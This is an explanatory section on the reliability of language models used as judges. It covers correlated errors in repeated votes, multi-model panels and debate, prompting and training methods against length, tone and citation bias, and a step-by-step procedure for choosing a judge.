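Yang and colleagues describe this with a model in which each item has its own chance of getting a correct vote. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if that chance is the same for every item, and 1 if the judge is always right on some items and always wrong on the rest. For three votes, their model simplifies to

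$$\text{majority accuracy} = p + p(1-p)(2p-1)\,\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{1+\rho}$$

The final fraction is the share of the independent gain (or loss) that survives. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Accuracy of three votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 0.2 | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 71.4% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% |

On LLMBar, the correlation between repeated votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. At those correlations, repeated voting gives less than 0.2% of the gain expected from independent votes for Qwen3 and about 5% to 7% for MiniMax. Predictions that accounted for the correlation were typically within a percentage point of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence typically missed by 8 points on LLMBar and 9 on PandaLM.

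### Panels of different models

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposes a panel of smaller judges from different makers as an alternative to a single large judge. Judges from different makers should make more varied mistakes. If their errors were independent, three small judges that are each right 75% of the time would be right 84% of the time by majority vote.

But a panel can also be worse than its best member. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, with independent errors, their majority vote is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker judges overrule the strong one's correct answers more often than its mistakes.

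Models from different makers don't make independent errors either. In Yang and colleagues' tests, mixed panels were less accurate than they would have been with independent errors. All the judges saw the same prompt, and they may have learned similar preferences from similar training data, which could also explain why Rao and Callison-Burch's judges shared so many errors.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested two panels of three models in December 2025. The judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. On the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and on the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the share of pairs on which the verdict differed between the two orders.

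| Panel | Best member, easy | Panel, easy | Best member, hard | Panel, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B | 7.2% | 6.7% | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.3% | 11.6% | 41.5% | 40.0% |

Both panels were more consistent than their best members, but the weaker panel remained far less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The weaker panel included DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, so it was not really a panel of small models. The gains were also smaller on the hard set, where developers would need them most.

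These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, so they don't show how many more right answers a developer would get from a panel. Voting should improve consistency even if the judges share a bias, because it averages out some of their random flips.

Having the judges debate their verdicts was less reliable than having them vote. In the same study, copies of one model debated in different roles, such as critic and scientist. For Qwen3 4B, inconsistency rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy set and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard one. For Qwen3 30B, it rose on the easy set but fell on the hard one, from 64.9% to 51.8%.

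Yang and colleagues saw large gains when a weak judge debated a strong one. Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% on LLMBar after debating, 24 points above their first-round result. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% by itself, so the debate did no better than the stronger judge alone. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, and the researchers didn't log how often this happened.

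### Prompting against bias

Soumik compared nine ways of reducing a judge's bias without retraining it. The most successful on MT-Bench combined step-by-step reasoning with a five-part rubric and judged each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts differed, the result was a tie. The table shows agreement with human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs and with the correct labels on about 200 LLMBar pairs.

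| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, reasoning only | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |

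The paper mainly concludes that a cheaper judge with the right prompt can beat more expensive ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% accuracy at about $0.001 per comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about $0.015. The accuracy difference is well within the margin of error, so it is safer to conclude that Flash matched Claude at a fifteenth of the cost. Of the two Gemini judges, Flash gained 7.5 points and the higher-tier Pro gained nothing, but one pair of models is too little evidence that weaker judges generally benefit more.

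The same combined method helped on MT-Bench but lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 13 points, largely because the two tests treat ties differently. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but with the plain prompt, every judge except Claude called only 3% to 4% of them ties. Turning inconsistent verdicts into ties brought those judges closer to the human labels. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong. Counting each inconsistent pair as half right would have removed much of the loss.

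Claude's MT-Bench result has a different explanation. With the plain prompt, it already called 24% of pairs ties, but apparently it often chose the wrong pairs. With reasoning alone, it called only 4% of pairs ties, and its agreement rose to 65.2%.

None of the methods reliably reduced the preference for longer answers, and the combined prompt slightly increased Claude's preference for formatted text. Soumik recommends giving the answers the same formatting before judging, which removes the cue instead of asking the judge to ignore it.

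Another simple change is to fix the criteria in advance. In the December 2025 study, a judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair of answers to that question. This reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16.1%. The researchers think judges otherwise change their criteria depending on which answers they see. A fixed rubric would correct that, but if the judge wrote a bad rubric, it would apply the same mistake to every pair.

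### Training against bias

Further training can change a judge's learned preferences, which a prompt leaves in place. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, who measured 12 biases in 18 judges, also trained judges to resist them. They took pairs of good and bad answers and had GPT-4o write extra bad answers that contained subtle errors but had a misleading feature, such as a confident tone or invented citations. They then had GPT-4o check that the original good answer was still better, and dropped the 11.9% of new examples that failed.

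For judges that write out a verdict, the researchers began with a few examples of GPT-4o's reasoning and then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the judge for each correct verdict. For reward models, which give each answer a score $s$, they minimised

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(\text{good})/\tau}}{e^{s(\text{good})/\tau} + e^{s(\text{bad})/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(\text{misleading}_i)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. The loss is small only if the good answer scores well above the ordinary bad answer and all the misleading ones.

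The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B as a judge that writes out its verdicts. "Verdicts lost" is the share of its correct verdicts that became wrong when the researchers introduced a misleading feature.

| Training | Verdicts lost | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, misleading pairs | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary pairs only | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% | 61.8% |
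| With misleading answers | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% | 59.3% |

Compared with ordinary training, adding the misleading answers nearly halved the verdicts lost. It also lowered accuracy by 1 point on the original pairs, 3.7 points on JudgeBench and 2.5 points on RM-Bench, another test of judges. Adding more misleading pairs, until they equaled the ordinary ones in number, made the judge lose slightly more verdicts (11.9%) and lowered its score on a fourth test, RMB, from 60.7% to 53.2%.

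The accuracy on misleading pairs is suspiciously high. A judge that ignored tone and citations should score about the same on both kinds of pair, but this one scored 5 points higher when the misleading features were present. The two reward models that the researchers trained scored 5 and 6.5 points higher. In the training data, GPT-4o had added the style features only to bad answers, so the judges may have learned to treat a confident tone or a citation as a sign of a bad answer. They might then mark down a good answer with genuine citations. The test can't detect this because, unlike Lukassen and colleagues' padding test, it never adds the style features to the better answer.

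Training a judge against bias doesn't make up for weaker judging ability. After training, Qwen2.5 7B lost about as many verdicts to misleading features as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (10.8% against 10.2%), but it was still 12 percentage points less accurate on the original pairs. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters trained the same way, accuracy rose with size, both for judges that write out their verdicts and for reward models. The larger judges that write out verdicts also lost fewer of them to misleading features, while the reward models lost few at every size.

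General training as a judge doesn't guarantee resistance to bias either. In the December 2025 study, five of six fine-tuned judges were more consistent than the models they came from. For one of them, Prometheus 2 7B, inconsistency on the hard set fell from 76.5% to 59.2%. Yet it lost 42.4% of its correct verdicts in Zhou, Huang and colleagues' tests, more than any other judge. It had apparently become more consistent without learning to ignore superficial features.

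### Choosing a judge

No published ranking can tell developers which judge will work on their own task, but a modest set of labelled answers can. A practical procedure is:

1. **Collect answers from the real task, at its real difficulty.** Include right and wrong answers, and take many of the wrong ones from the strongest model the judge will have to grade, whose mistakes are usually the hardest to catch.

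2. **Label enough wrong answers.** If the strongest model is right 90% of the time, 500 of its answers will contain only about 50 wrong ones. A judge that rejects 60% of those has a margin of error of about 14 points. With 200 wrong answers, the margin is 7.

3. **Start with the cheapest plausible judge, set up exactly as it will run.** Give it a reference answer or rubric if one exists, and judge pairs in both orders. Record unreadable verdicts separately instead of assigning them a default. Then calculate the true positive and true negative rates for each graded model.

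4. **Read the errors before choosing a remedy.** If the judge missed a step it could have checked, try reasoning. If it lacked the answer, supply one or find a judge that can solve the problem. If it seems to react to length or tone, change that feature in both the better and the worse answers and see what happens. If it may be grading its own model's answers, try a judge from another family.

5. **Count shared errors before paying for a panel.** Three judges that each fail on a quarter of the items should produce a wrong majority on about 16% of them if their errors are independent. If the figure is close to 25%, the panel adds almost nothing.

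6. **Test a stronger judge on the same items.** It is worth the extra cost if it rejects clearly more of the strongest model's wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. If no judge is accurate enough, use the expert labels to correct the scores.

7. **Confirm the choice on labelled answers that played no part in it.** Suppose ten set-ups are all truly right 70% of the time and make independent errors. On 200 items, the best of them will look about 5 points better than it is, purely by luck. Repeat the check when a stronger model arrives or the judge's maker releases a new version.
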